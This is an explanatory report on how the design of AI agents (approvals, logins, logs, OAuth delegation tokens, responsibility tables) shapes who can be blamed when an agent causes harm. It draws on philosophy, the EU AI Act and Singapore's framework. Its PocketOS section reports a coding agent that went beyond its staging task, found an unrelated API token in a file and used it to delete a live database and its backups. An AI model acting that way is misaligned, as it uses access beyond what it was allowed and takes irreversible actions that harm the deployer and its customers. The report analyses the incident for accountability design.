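# How the design of AI agents determines who can be held responsible afterward

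## What must be true before a person can be blamed for an agent's act

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools. It can pay a bill, delete a database or send an email by itself, whereas a chatbot only writes text for a person to use. When an agent's action harms someone, who should answer for it depends a great deal on choices people made before the agent ran, such as whose login it would use, which actions would need a person's approval and what the software would record. Philosophers, lawyers and accident investigators have argued for decades about responsibility in government departments, nuclear reactors and autopilots, and most of the useful ideas come from those debates.

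### A payment of 48,000 dollars

Suppose a company that makes pumps uses an agent for its purchasing. An employee tells the agent to clear the open invoices. One of them is a $48,000 bill that a fraudster emailed in the name of a supplier that does not exist. The agent does not find the supplier in the company's files, so it adds it, using the bank details on the bill, and prepares the payment. Payments above $10,000 need a person's approval. The approver, who has sixty payments waiting, sees a name and an amount and clicks yes. Three weeks later, an accountant looks for the delivery and finds none.

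The fraudster deserves more blame than anyone, but the police may never find the fraudster, and somebody on the company's side might still have stopped the payment. The candidates are:

- the employee who gave the agent the task
- the approver who clicked yes
- the engineer who, seven months earlier, gave the agent permission both to add suppliers and to pay them
- the supervisor, who could pause the agent at any time, and who ten days earlier had opened a report listing three suppliers that the agent had added by itself
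- the executive who bought the product
- the developer, meaning the company that built and sold it

The pump company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. It never named an owner, a staff member who answers for this agent.

An agent of this kind is mostly a language model plus a wrapper, an ordinary program that coordinates the work. The wrapper sends the model the task and the relevant documents, and the model returns a recommended next step. If the wrapper accepts the step, it makes a tool call, which is a request to another piece of software to do one definite thing, such as adding a supplier or paying an account. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns much of the causal responsibility to the wrapper, because the wrapper activates the tools, however bad the model's recommendation was. This matters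 for blame because people write the wrapper's rules, and somebody could have required a check before the tool added a supplier.

The 10,000-dollar rule is an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person or a checking program allows the next action. Singapore's government recommends such checkpoints to make humans "meaningfully accountable", according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 ministry announcement.

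The agent logs in to the payment system through a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Two other agents use the same account, so the payment system cannot tell the three apart. NIST, the US standards agency, objects to shared logins because accountability requires verifying who is attempting a transaction.

Finally, the log is the stored record of what an agent did, with what inputs, when and under whose authority. Ideally, an investigator can use it to trace an action back through every agent and tool to the person who authorised it. This path is the responsibility chain. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reported in March 2026 that a NIST project on agent identity has a similar aim. The pump company's log records the time, the amount, the name of the shared account and the approver's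 click. It omits the employee's instruction, the forged bill and what the approver's screen showed.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the payment may be asking any of five questions, and the answers can be five different people.

| Meaning | The question | Someone it could fall on |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose act or omission helped bring it about? | The employee, whose instruction started the run |
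| Having the duty | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The approver |
| Deserving moral blame | Who did wrong? | The supervisor, if the report was a clear warning |
| Owing compensation | Who must make good the loss? | The developer, if the contract says so |
| Owing an explanation | Who must account for what they did and why? | The executive, even if the purchase was sensible |

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes cause, blame and duty using the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills several colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths but should not be blamed for them. If she belongs to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she is also to blame. Her duties are separate from both cause and blame, and include checking the tubes for cracks and making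 sure the room is sealed.

Devitt, who writes about military AI, reports a similar list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI that has no separate entry for explanation and adds the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Explanation deserves its own row because people can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues this from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would wrong the family if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

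On Kiener's account, a person owes an answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. This differs from strict liability, the legal rule under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were, because the lorry driver can still escape blame by showing that he took due care.

### Four conditions for blame

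Blame needs more than a causal link. Four things have to hold:

1. Duty: the person had a duty to guard against this kind of harm.
2. Control: the person had real control over whether it happened.
3. Knowledge: the person knew of the danger or should have known.
4. Proof: the record can show all this.

Duty, control and knowledge decide whether blame is fair. Proof decides whether anyone can show that it is.

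Blame has long required control and knowledge. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts around their action and can freely choose among alternatives. Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), writes that the person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and that they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

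Duty matters because so many people help cause an act. Everyone on the list of candidates helped cause the payment, and so, in a weak sense, did whoever set up the company's email. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, an executive's failures may have contributed less than those of the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, the executive may still count as one of the most important causes.

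A person has real control over a decision only if they have realistic alternatives. Officials often say they had no choice, but Thompson advises against taking this literally. They usually had a choice between disagreeable options, and a fair judgement has to specify those options. The approver could either click yes or find the bill behind each of sixty payments, which would take five hours at five minutes each, so they had some control, but not much. Devitt worries about people in this position, whose organisation has given them decisions they cannot make well. Devitt also denies that someone misinformed by others can be morally blameworthy, unless they blocked the information themselves.

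Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen the specific mistake; it is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. What a person should have known depends partly on notice, meaning information that actually reached them and should have alerted them to a danger. The supervisor opened a report that listed three new suppliers, though it is arguable whether three unfamiliar names should have alarmed anybody. The employee received no comparable information.

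Proof is a different sort of condition, since a person can deserve blame that nobody can prove. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict: the action, its context, whether it broke a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and some guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. The paper also proves that if the record leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Suppose the pump company had a rule that every payment to a new supplier needs a second approval. Its log does not mark suppliers as new, so more lines of the same log would not settle whether the payment broke the rule. Gaps in the record also hurt careful people, because the log would show the same click even if the approver had opened the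 forged bill and studied it for ten minutes.

### When nobody meets the conditions

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of fair blame. Matthias, who coined the term, begins his argument with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe how they will behave. As long as a machine behaves as described, the operator is in control and is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

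Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, uses them to choose its route, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the choice of route rested on data the rover gathered on Mars.

Matthias sees the same loss of control in the history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct all of it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue while the machine is in service, so some errors are part of its normal working. An agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later. He concludes that by this point nobody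 has enough control to be blamed justly, and that giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends this reasoning to present-day agents and argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does. That is true of everyone at the pump company. But complete control is a very demanding standard, and a manager of human employees does not meet it either.

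Matthias suggests in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift that strands a passenger may not be responsible for that particular delay, but might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* develops this idea, using as its central example a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew about the condition, could weigh the risk, and chose to drive. Similarly, people who deploy an autonomous system cannot predict which error it will make, but they can and should foresee the kinds of error. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility where the harm was unforeseeable.

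For the payment case this seems mostly right. Fake invoices are an old fraud, and it is easy to foresee what could happen when the same software may both add suppliers and pay them. But the reply works much better for some people than for others. The chapter picks out the user as the most obvious culprit, such as the commander who deploys the weapon or the person in the self-driving car. Yet an employee whose boss told them to use the purchasing agent is not much like a driver who decided to risk a seizure. The executive who bought the agent and the engineer are closer matches. "Real control" therefore has to include control over earlier decisions, and an inquiry has to look for whoever made them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that the word "autonomous" gets in the way of this search. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, they point out, humans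 defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

Kiener finds an abundance of responsible people where others see a gap. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when it mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres with poor grip in the wet. The car skids and crashes. Neither contribution would have been enough alone, yet both people owe the victims an answer, and adding more contributors would not release either of them from that duty. The difficulty is then practical, because nobody can hold so many people to account and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that once people answer to each other properly there may be little need for blame, although blame can still follow where the answers reveal fault. This fills the gap with explanations, so anyone who thinks a serious harm calls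 for a culprit will say that the gap remains.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies into those that doubt responsibility gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* is in the first group, while *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome.

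### Many hands

Political theorists had identified a related problem in government long before Matthias wrote. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and argued that the usual responses, hierarchical and collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask how each person contributed to the outcome and how free they were to act.

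Many hands and responsibility gaps look alike from outside, but they call for different remedies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were at fault, and more evidence helps establish who was responsible for what, and how far. In a true gap, no one is at fault, so more evidence does not help. An investigator who cannot find a culprit at the pump company should therefore suspect that the log recorded too little before concluding that there is no culprit.

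Thompson argues against a common excuse in organisations, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This may well be true of the approver, but if it excuses the approver, it also excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. He admits that even after an inquiry has given everyone their share of blame, the harm from a large disaster can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to watch the organisation's structure and, where it is defective, change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

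### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite failure is to blame someone too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technological system.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve on a nuclear reactor jammed open and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed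 the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made errors, but they were working with wrong information in a control room that other people had designed.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. The crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Under the US certification standards that Elish discusses, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers a weakness in the handoff from autopilot to pilot, so when the handoff fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible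 for the aircraft. Over that time, control has increasingly spread to computers, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

Not every automated accident ends this way. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame went to the manufacturer. Elish observes that the public heard of these accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already located the fault, whereas crumple zones tend to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. With a few chosen cases she can show how the pattern arises but not how common it is, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not about legal liability. (Researchers have since run experiments on whom onlookers blame.)

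Elish's concept of the crumple zone describes who may absorb the blame when a complex system leaves a gap in accountability. It does not explain why the gap arises. At the pump company, that person would be the approver, who had a duty and whose click is timestamped in the log. But the approver had little control, and the screen did not show that the agent had added the supplier that same morning. A different design could have recorded the engineer's decision about permissions seven months earlier, but this log does not include it, so an investigator working from the log would find only the approver.

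## Deciding in advance who answers for what

Nobody at the pump company had to sign off on letting one agent both add suppliers and pay them. A deployer can prevent this by assigning responsibilities in writing before launch. For each kind of action the agent can take, the document lists who sets the limits, who may approve the action, who monitors it and who can stop it. It also lists who takes over each duty when the person responsible leaves.

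### A table for one agent

The pump company could have written the following table for its purchasing agent. Each cell lists the person who holds the duty now, then their successor.

| Action | Sets the limits | Approves | Watches | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier | Ines, then Omar | Wei, then Dana | Priya, then Jon | Priya, then Jon |
| Pay up to $10,000 | Ines, then Omar | Nobody | Priya, then Jon | Marta, then Lewis |
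| Pay more than $10,000 | Ines, then Omar | Marta, then Lewis | Priya, then Jon | Marta, then Lewis |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ines, then Omar | Forbidden to the agent | Priya, then Jon | Priya, then Jon |

Ines, who manages the finance systems, is the agent's owner, so she answers for the whole table. Wei keeps the supplier records, and Priya runs accounts payable. Marta, the treasurer, can freeze the company's bank login even if the agent's off switch fails.

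Assigning nobody to check an action is also a decision. Ines has accepted that the agent will sometimes pay a small false bill without anyone looking, and if it does, she is the person to ask. Someone still needs to watch for the forbidden action, because the limit meant to prevent it might not work.

With this table, the forged $48,000 bill would have reached Wei before it reached Marta. Wei would only have had to decide whether the supplier existed, and a company adds new suppliers far less often than it makes payments.

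The person named in each entry must have the authority, time and information that the duty needs. Assigning someone a duty doesn't give them control or knowledge, and it would be unfair to blame them without those. Suppose the agent proposes eight new suppliers a week, and Wei needs fifteen minutes to check each one by phoning a number he has found independently. That is two hours a week, which he can probably spare. He also needs a screen that shows him the bill and where the bank details came from. And he must be able to reject a supplier that a purchasing manager wants urgently, without the manager overruling him. If any of this is missing, the company should change the job or assign it to someone else before launch.

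Probably the easiest mistake to make is giving someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. If Priya may watch the agent but needs the purchasing director's consent to pause it, the last column should name the director instead of her, along with someone who can act when the director is unavailable.

An entry can also become outdated after launch. If Ines resigns in March, the company closes her login that day, but the agent has its own login and keeps paying invoices. Omar's name in the table helps only if somebody tells him and he accepts the job. The company could add the agent to the checklist it uses when staff leave, and pause the agent if no successor has signed by the owner's last day.

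If a company wants a committee to be the owner, it should name one member who can act alone between meetings and who answers for those actions. A committee can sensibly choose the $10,000 limit, but it can't respond to an emergency at two in the morning. When someone asks it for an explanation, each member can also blame the others, which recreates the problem of many hands.

Carefully deciding who is responsible for each system takes time, and a firm may have many systems. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, assert that most organisations do not know who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a firm with 500 staff would have over 40,000. Most are not agents, since the count includes service accounts, automated workflows and the keys that programs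 use to log in to each other. If every employee were responsible for eighty, few would have time to look after them, so a firm has to group the harmless ones and carefully assign responsibility only for those that can do serious or irreversible damage.

### What the official texts require

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes part of this allocation compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, roughly the developer in this report's terms, to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

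Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs. These requirements are close to the test for the table. Article 26 explicitly requires authority, and the requirement for information follows largely from Article 14. Time is not mentioned, although a regulator could reasonably read it into "support", since a competent person with sixty decisions waiting is not well supported.

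These duties do not yet apply because an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date that law came into force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

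The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements. The same law weakens a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge.

Even after 2027, the pump company would probably have no duties under Article 26, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the company bought a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would have the deployer's duties under that article, and the agent's developer would have the design duties under Article 14.

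Singapore's framework for AI agents dates from 22 January 2026 and applies to every organisation that deploys them in the country, whether it built the agents or bought them. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks at the start, making humans accountable, using technical controls, and setting out responsibilities for end users. The accountability part divides responsibilities among the people and firms involved, including outside vendors. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the framework, ties an agent's risk to the scope of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how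 much the agent does by itself. IMDA recommends setting limits during planning, such as restricting which tools and outside systems the agent can reach.

The harder an action is to reverse, the more care its row in the allocation table usually deserves. Wei can remove a bad supplier record in a minute, but the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

### What a contract can move

The pump company bought its agent, so its contract with the developer allocates some of the responsibility. A contract can assign tasks, such as requiring the developer to fix security faults within a week or to warn customers before it changes the underlying model. It can also set out who pays when something goes wrong. An indemnity obliges one firm to cover another's losses, and a liability cap limits what a firm will have to pay.

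Standard terms of service for software usually favour the developer. They tend to disclaim warranties, cap the developer's liability at roughly the fees the customer has paid, and leave the customer to check the output. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a pump manufacturer will probably accept them as written.

But a contract clause cannot change who controls the agent. If only the developer can change which tool calls the wrapper lets through, a term making the deployer responsible for those calls gives the deployer a duty it cannot fulfil alone, like the one Priya had when she needed the director's consent. The deployer may end up paying for the damage, which can be a reasonable commercial bargain, but it would be odd to say that the deployer had done wrong.

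A contract between the deployer and the developer does not bind outsiders. If the agent sends a genuine supplier's money to the wrong account, the supplier can still demand payment from the pump company because it never agreed to the developer's terms. The contract determines only how the two firms divide the loss. It also cannot transfer duties that a statute places on the deployer. A firm subject to Article 26 may hire a contractor to supply the overseers, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

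Warning users may also not be enough to shift responsibility to them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. The case concerned published text, so it is only suggestive for agents that make payments or delete data, where the harm may be done before anyone can check.

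The law does not always settle who bears a loss. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that liability for agents has essential gaps, especially for model developers. Contract terms matter more in these gaps, because a loss that the law does not shift tends to stay with whoever suffered it unless a contract shifts it.

A deployer can partly address this in the table by marking, beside each action, which controls belong to another firm, who at that firm can change them, and how quickly that person has promised to respond. For example, if a model update makes the purchasing agent behave strangely, Priya can pause the agent, but only the developer can restore the old model.

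### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Four firms shared control of that action, and none of them had written down who would answer for it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an area for testing code away from the live service.

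In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a mismatched login, searched for an API token (a string of characters that lets software give commands to another system), and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses at Railway, its hosting company. The token also allowed deleting data, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database, which took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

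On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by Monday. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the fullest account from Railway's side.

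| Party | What it controlled | Its account of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Where it stored the token, what the agent could reach, whether it kept recent backups elsewhere | Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and says PocketOS did not know that the token could delete data |
| Cursor, developer of the agent product | Which commands the product would block or hold for approval | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
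| Anthropic, developer of the model | How it trained the model to behave when a task hits an obstacle | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
| Railway, the hosting company | What each token allowed, whether a deletion needed confirmation, whether anyone could undo it | Abdelwahab says the agent used an old route with no undo and a token with too much access |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway tokens could not be restricted, so every one was "effectively root", meaning it had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

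They may both be largely right. The limits Abdelwahab lists mostly concern where a token works. Only the option for outside apps acting on a user's behalf limits which actions are allowed. A token confined to staging would have saved the database. But PocketOS wanted this token to manage web addresses, presumably for its live service, and a token confined to that service might still have been able to delete the live data.

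Railway's position is weaker on the lack of an undo. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but erased it at once if software sent the same command directly. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a customer using that command by hand on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, deleting the wrong volume and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

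So somebody at Railway had been warned that one mistaken command could wipe out a customer's business data. It isn't clear whether the complaint ever reached anyone with the authority to change the command. An allocation table for that command would have listed whom the support employee should tell. On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay. Railway made the change so quickly that it could probably have made it before the deletion, which means it had real control over how bad the loss would be.

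PocketOS had some control too. The blog post *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (genxjamerican, 2026) accepts Crane's complaints about the other companies but objects that he leaves himself out. Crane can fairly answer that he did not know what the token could do and that the process for creating it gave no warning. The loss of the backups is harder to excuse. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says this was buried, but some of his customers could not operate without PocketOS, so he had good reason to find out where the only recent copy of their data was.

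According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. If so, as a watcher he clearly fails the test of having enough time to step in, because nobody can read a command, understand it and stop it in nine seconds.

Much less is known about the faults of Cursor and Anthropic. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that destroy live systems. He also quotes the explanation the agent wrote when he asked why it had deleted the volume, and he treats it as a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible one whatever actually led to the action. In it, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the volume with a Railway command, which the rule, read literally, did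 not cover.

Crane concludes more generally that instructions in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing". He leaves the model developer's responsibility for a later article. The two companies that published detailed accounts gave critics the most material, and the silence of the other two is not evidence that they did nothing wrong.

An ordinary allocation table might not have helped PocketOS. The agent was working in staging, so the company would have written rows for editing code and running tests, but none for deleting the live database, because nobody there thought the agent could do that. To be useful here, the table would have to start from everything the agent could do with the logins it could reach, including any that someone had left in a file and forgotten. And in a company this small, Crane's name might have filled most of the cells, in which case, even before the agent did anything,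 he would have failed the test of having enough time.

### Picking a scapegoat in advance

A sceptic may say that naming who is responsible for each task just lets a company choose its scapegoat before anything has gone wrong. This is a serious objection. A name in a table, like the approver's timestamped click, is among the easiest evidence for an investigator to find, and senior people usually write these tables and put junior people's names in them. If Wei's name is beside "add a supplier" but his screen never shows him the bill, he is worse off than with no table, because he has a documented duty that he cannot carry out.

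The other names in the table are Wei's best protection. If he misses a forged bill because the limits let through eighty new suppliers a week, the first column identifies Ines as the person responsible. Each person should also sign their own entry and have the right to record what they lack. If Wei writes that he cannot see the bills and Ines launches the agent anyway, she had notice of the risk and chose to take it.

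It also helps to separate answering for an incident from being blamed for it, as Kiener does. An owner who set sensible limits, gave people the time they needed and acted on every warning can explain this after an incident and deserves no blame. The sceptic's objection does apply to a company that dismisses the owner after every incident, whatever the explanation.

None of this helps people much if they cannot safely refuse. A clerk will usually sign a form when a manager hands it over, and a right to object is of little use to someone who expects to be punished for using it. A reviewer can at least check whether anyone has ever declined an entry or asked for a change. If nobody has, and the company has named people for dozens of agents, the signatures are probably poor evidence that those people agreed freely.

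## Giving each agent its own account and limited permissions

An allocation table helps little if nobody can match its names to what happened. At the pump company, the payment log records only a shared service account and the approver. The way software establishes who is acting determines whom a log can identify.

### From login to log entry

Suppose the employee who told the agent to clear the invoices is called Nadia, and that one day she pays a bill herself. Four things happen:

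1. Login: Nadia types her password, and a login server checks it.
2. Token: the server sends her browser a token, here a short text containing her name, what she may do and when the token expires. The server signs it cryptographically, so that other systems can detect a forgery.
3. Permission check: her browser sends the token to the payment system with her request. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether Nadia may pay bills.
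4. Log entry: the payment system makes the payment and writes down the time, the amount and the name in the token.

An agent goes through the same steps, except that its wrapper, rather than a browser, sends the token. Some agents skip the login and use an API key, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. The key in the PocketOS deletion was of this kind.

Checking who someone is (authentication) is separate from checking what they may do (authorization). In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may take that action for that person. They also point out that when an agent acts, the person who asked for the task, the software that chose the action, the program that holds the login and the service that receives the request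 can all be different. When Nadia pays a bill by hand, she fills the first three roles herself. When an agent pays it for her, a log with room for only one name cannot record everyone and everything involved.

### Four arrangements and their log entries

The pump company could choose among four ways for its purchasing agent to log in. The table shows the log entry each would produce for the forged bill, assuming Ines is the agent's owner.

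| Arrangement | Log entry | Whom it identifies | Whom it could wrongly identify | Whom it helps to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Nadia's login | `14:02 nadia PAY 48000` | Nadia | Nadia, if the agent acted without her knowledge | Anyone who could not use her login |
| Three agents share an account | `14:02 finance-bot PAY 48000` | No particular person | The owner of any of the three agents | Anyone who could not use the account |
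| The agent has its own account | `14:02 purchasing-agent PAY 48000` | Ines, through the allocation table | Ines, if somebody else's instruction was at fault | The owners of the other two agents |
| The agent has its own account and a token naming Nadia | `14:02 purchasing-agent FOR nadia PAY 48000` | Nadia and Ines | Nadia, if the agent went beyond what she asked | Everyone else who gives the agent tasks |

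Letting the agent use Nadia's login is the easiest option to set up and probably the worst for Nadia. The log entry for a payment looks the same whether she or the agent entered it. If the agent made a payment while she was at lunch, she needs some other record to prove she was away. A dishonest employee, on the other hand, can pay a friend's fake company and claim that the agent did it. The agent also gets all of Nadia's permissions, including any unrelated to invoices.

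When three agents share an account, the log doesn't show which one acted, so investigators can't use it to clear the people behind the other two. They might work out which agent was running at 14:02. If all three were, the only personal name they have from the log is the approver's.

Sharing an account also gives each agent every permission the others need. If one agent maintains the supplier records, all three can add suppliers, even though nobody decided that the purchasing agent should. Sharing makes it harder to stop a single agent, too. If Priya disables the account because the purchasing agent is misbehaving, she also stops the other two, which might be running payroll. A supervisor in that position has less control than the allocation table suggests.

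Giving the agent its own account solves most of these problems. Ines can give the purchasing agent permission to pay existing suppliers and nothing else, and Priya can switch off that agent alone. But forty employees might give the agent tasks, and the log entries would look the same whoever gave the task.

An agent with its own account can also let people do things they aren't permitted to do. Suppose an intern may not pay bills but may give the purchasing agent tasks. The payment system checks only the agent's account, which has permission to pay, so the intern can pay bills through the agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The usual remedy is to require that both the agent and the person have permission. *The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) recommends this for access to personal data.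 It works only if the receiving system can identify the person, so the token has to identify both the person and the agent.

### Delegation and impersonation

The technical standard for such tokens is older than today's agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can swap one token for another to act on somebody's behalf. It is part of OAuth, the family of standards behind most "allow this app to access your account" buttons.

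The standard distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that carries only Nadia's name, and the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both. For the pump company, a delegation token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.pumps.example",
  "aud":   "https://payments.pumps.example",
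  "sub":   "nadia@pumps.example",
  "scope": "pay_existing_suppliers",
  "exp":   1773067800,
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `aud` the system meant to receive it. `sub`, for subject, is the person with the authority, `scope` lists what the token allows, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The `act` field, for actor, names whoever is using that authority. Without `act`, this would be an impersonation token, and the payment would go into the log as Nadia's. (The field can also list earlier agents in a chain, which matters once agents pass work to each other.)

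To get a delegation token, the wrapper has to send the login server proof of both Nadia's identity and the agent's. If it sends only Nadia's, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Nadia's original token can also carry a `may_act` field, which names who is allowed to act for her, so the server can refuse an agent she never agreed to use.

The login server can limit an impersonation token to one task or a few minutes, which makes impersonation far safer than handing over a password. The server may also keep a record of the exchange, so an investigator who finds Nadia's name in the payment log should ask the people who run the server whether an agent had obtained a token in her name.

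A delegation token can fail too. The standard doesn't require login servers to put both names in the token, and even when both are there, a payment system that copies only `sub` into its log will produce an entry naming Nadia alone. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft of a further standard, notes that the existing ones do not define a consistent way to represent the actor across different types of token. Jones and colleagues also treat the exchange as a one-off event, so cancelling Nadia's token when she leaves the company doesn't necessarily cancel the one the agent got from it. A short expiry time limits how long the agent's token would keep working.

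### The Post Office Horizon case

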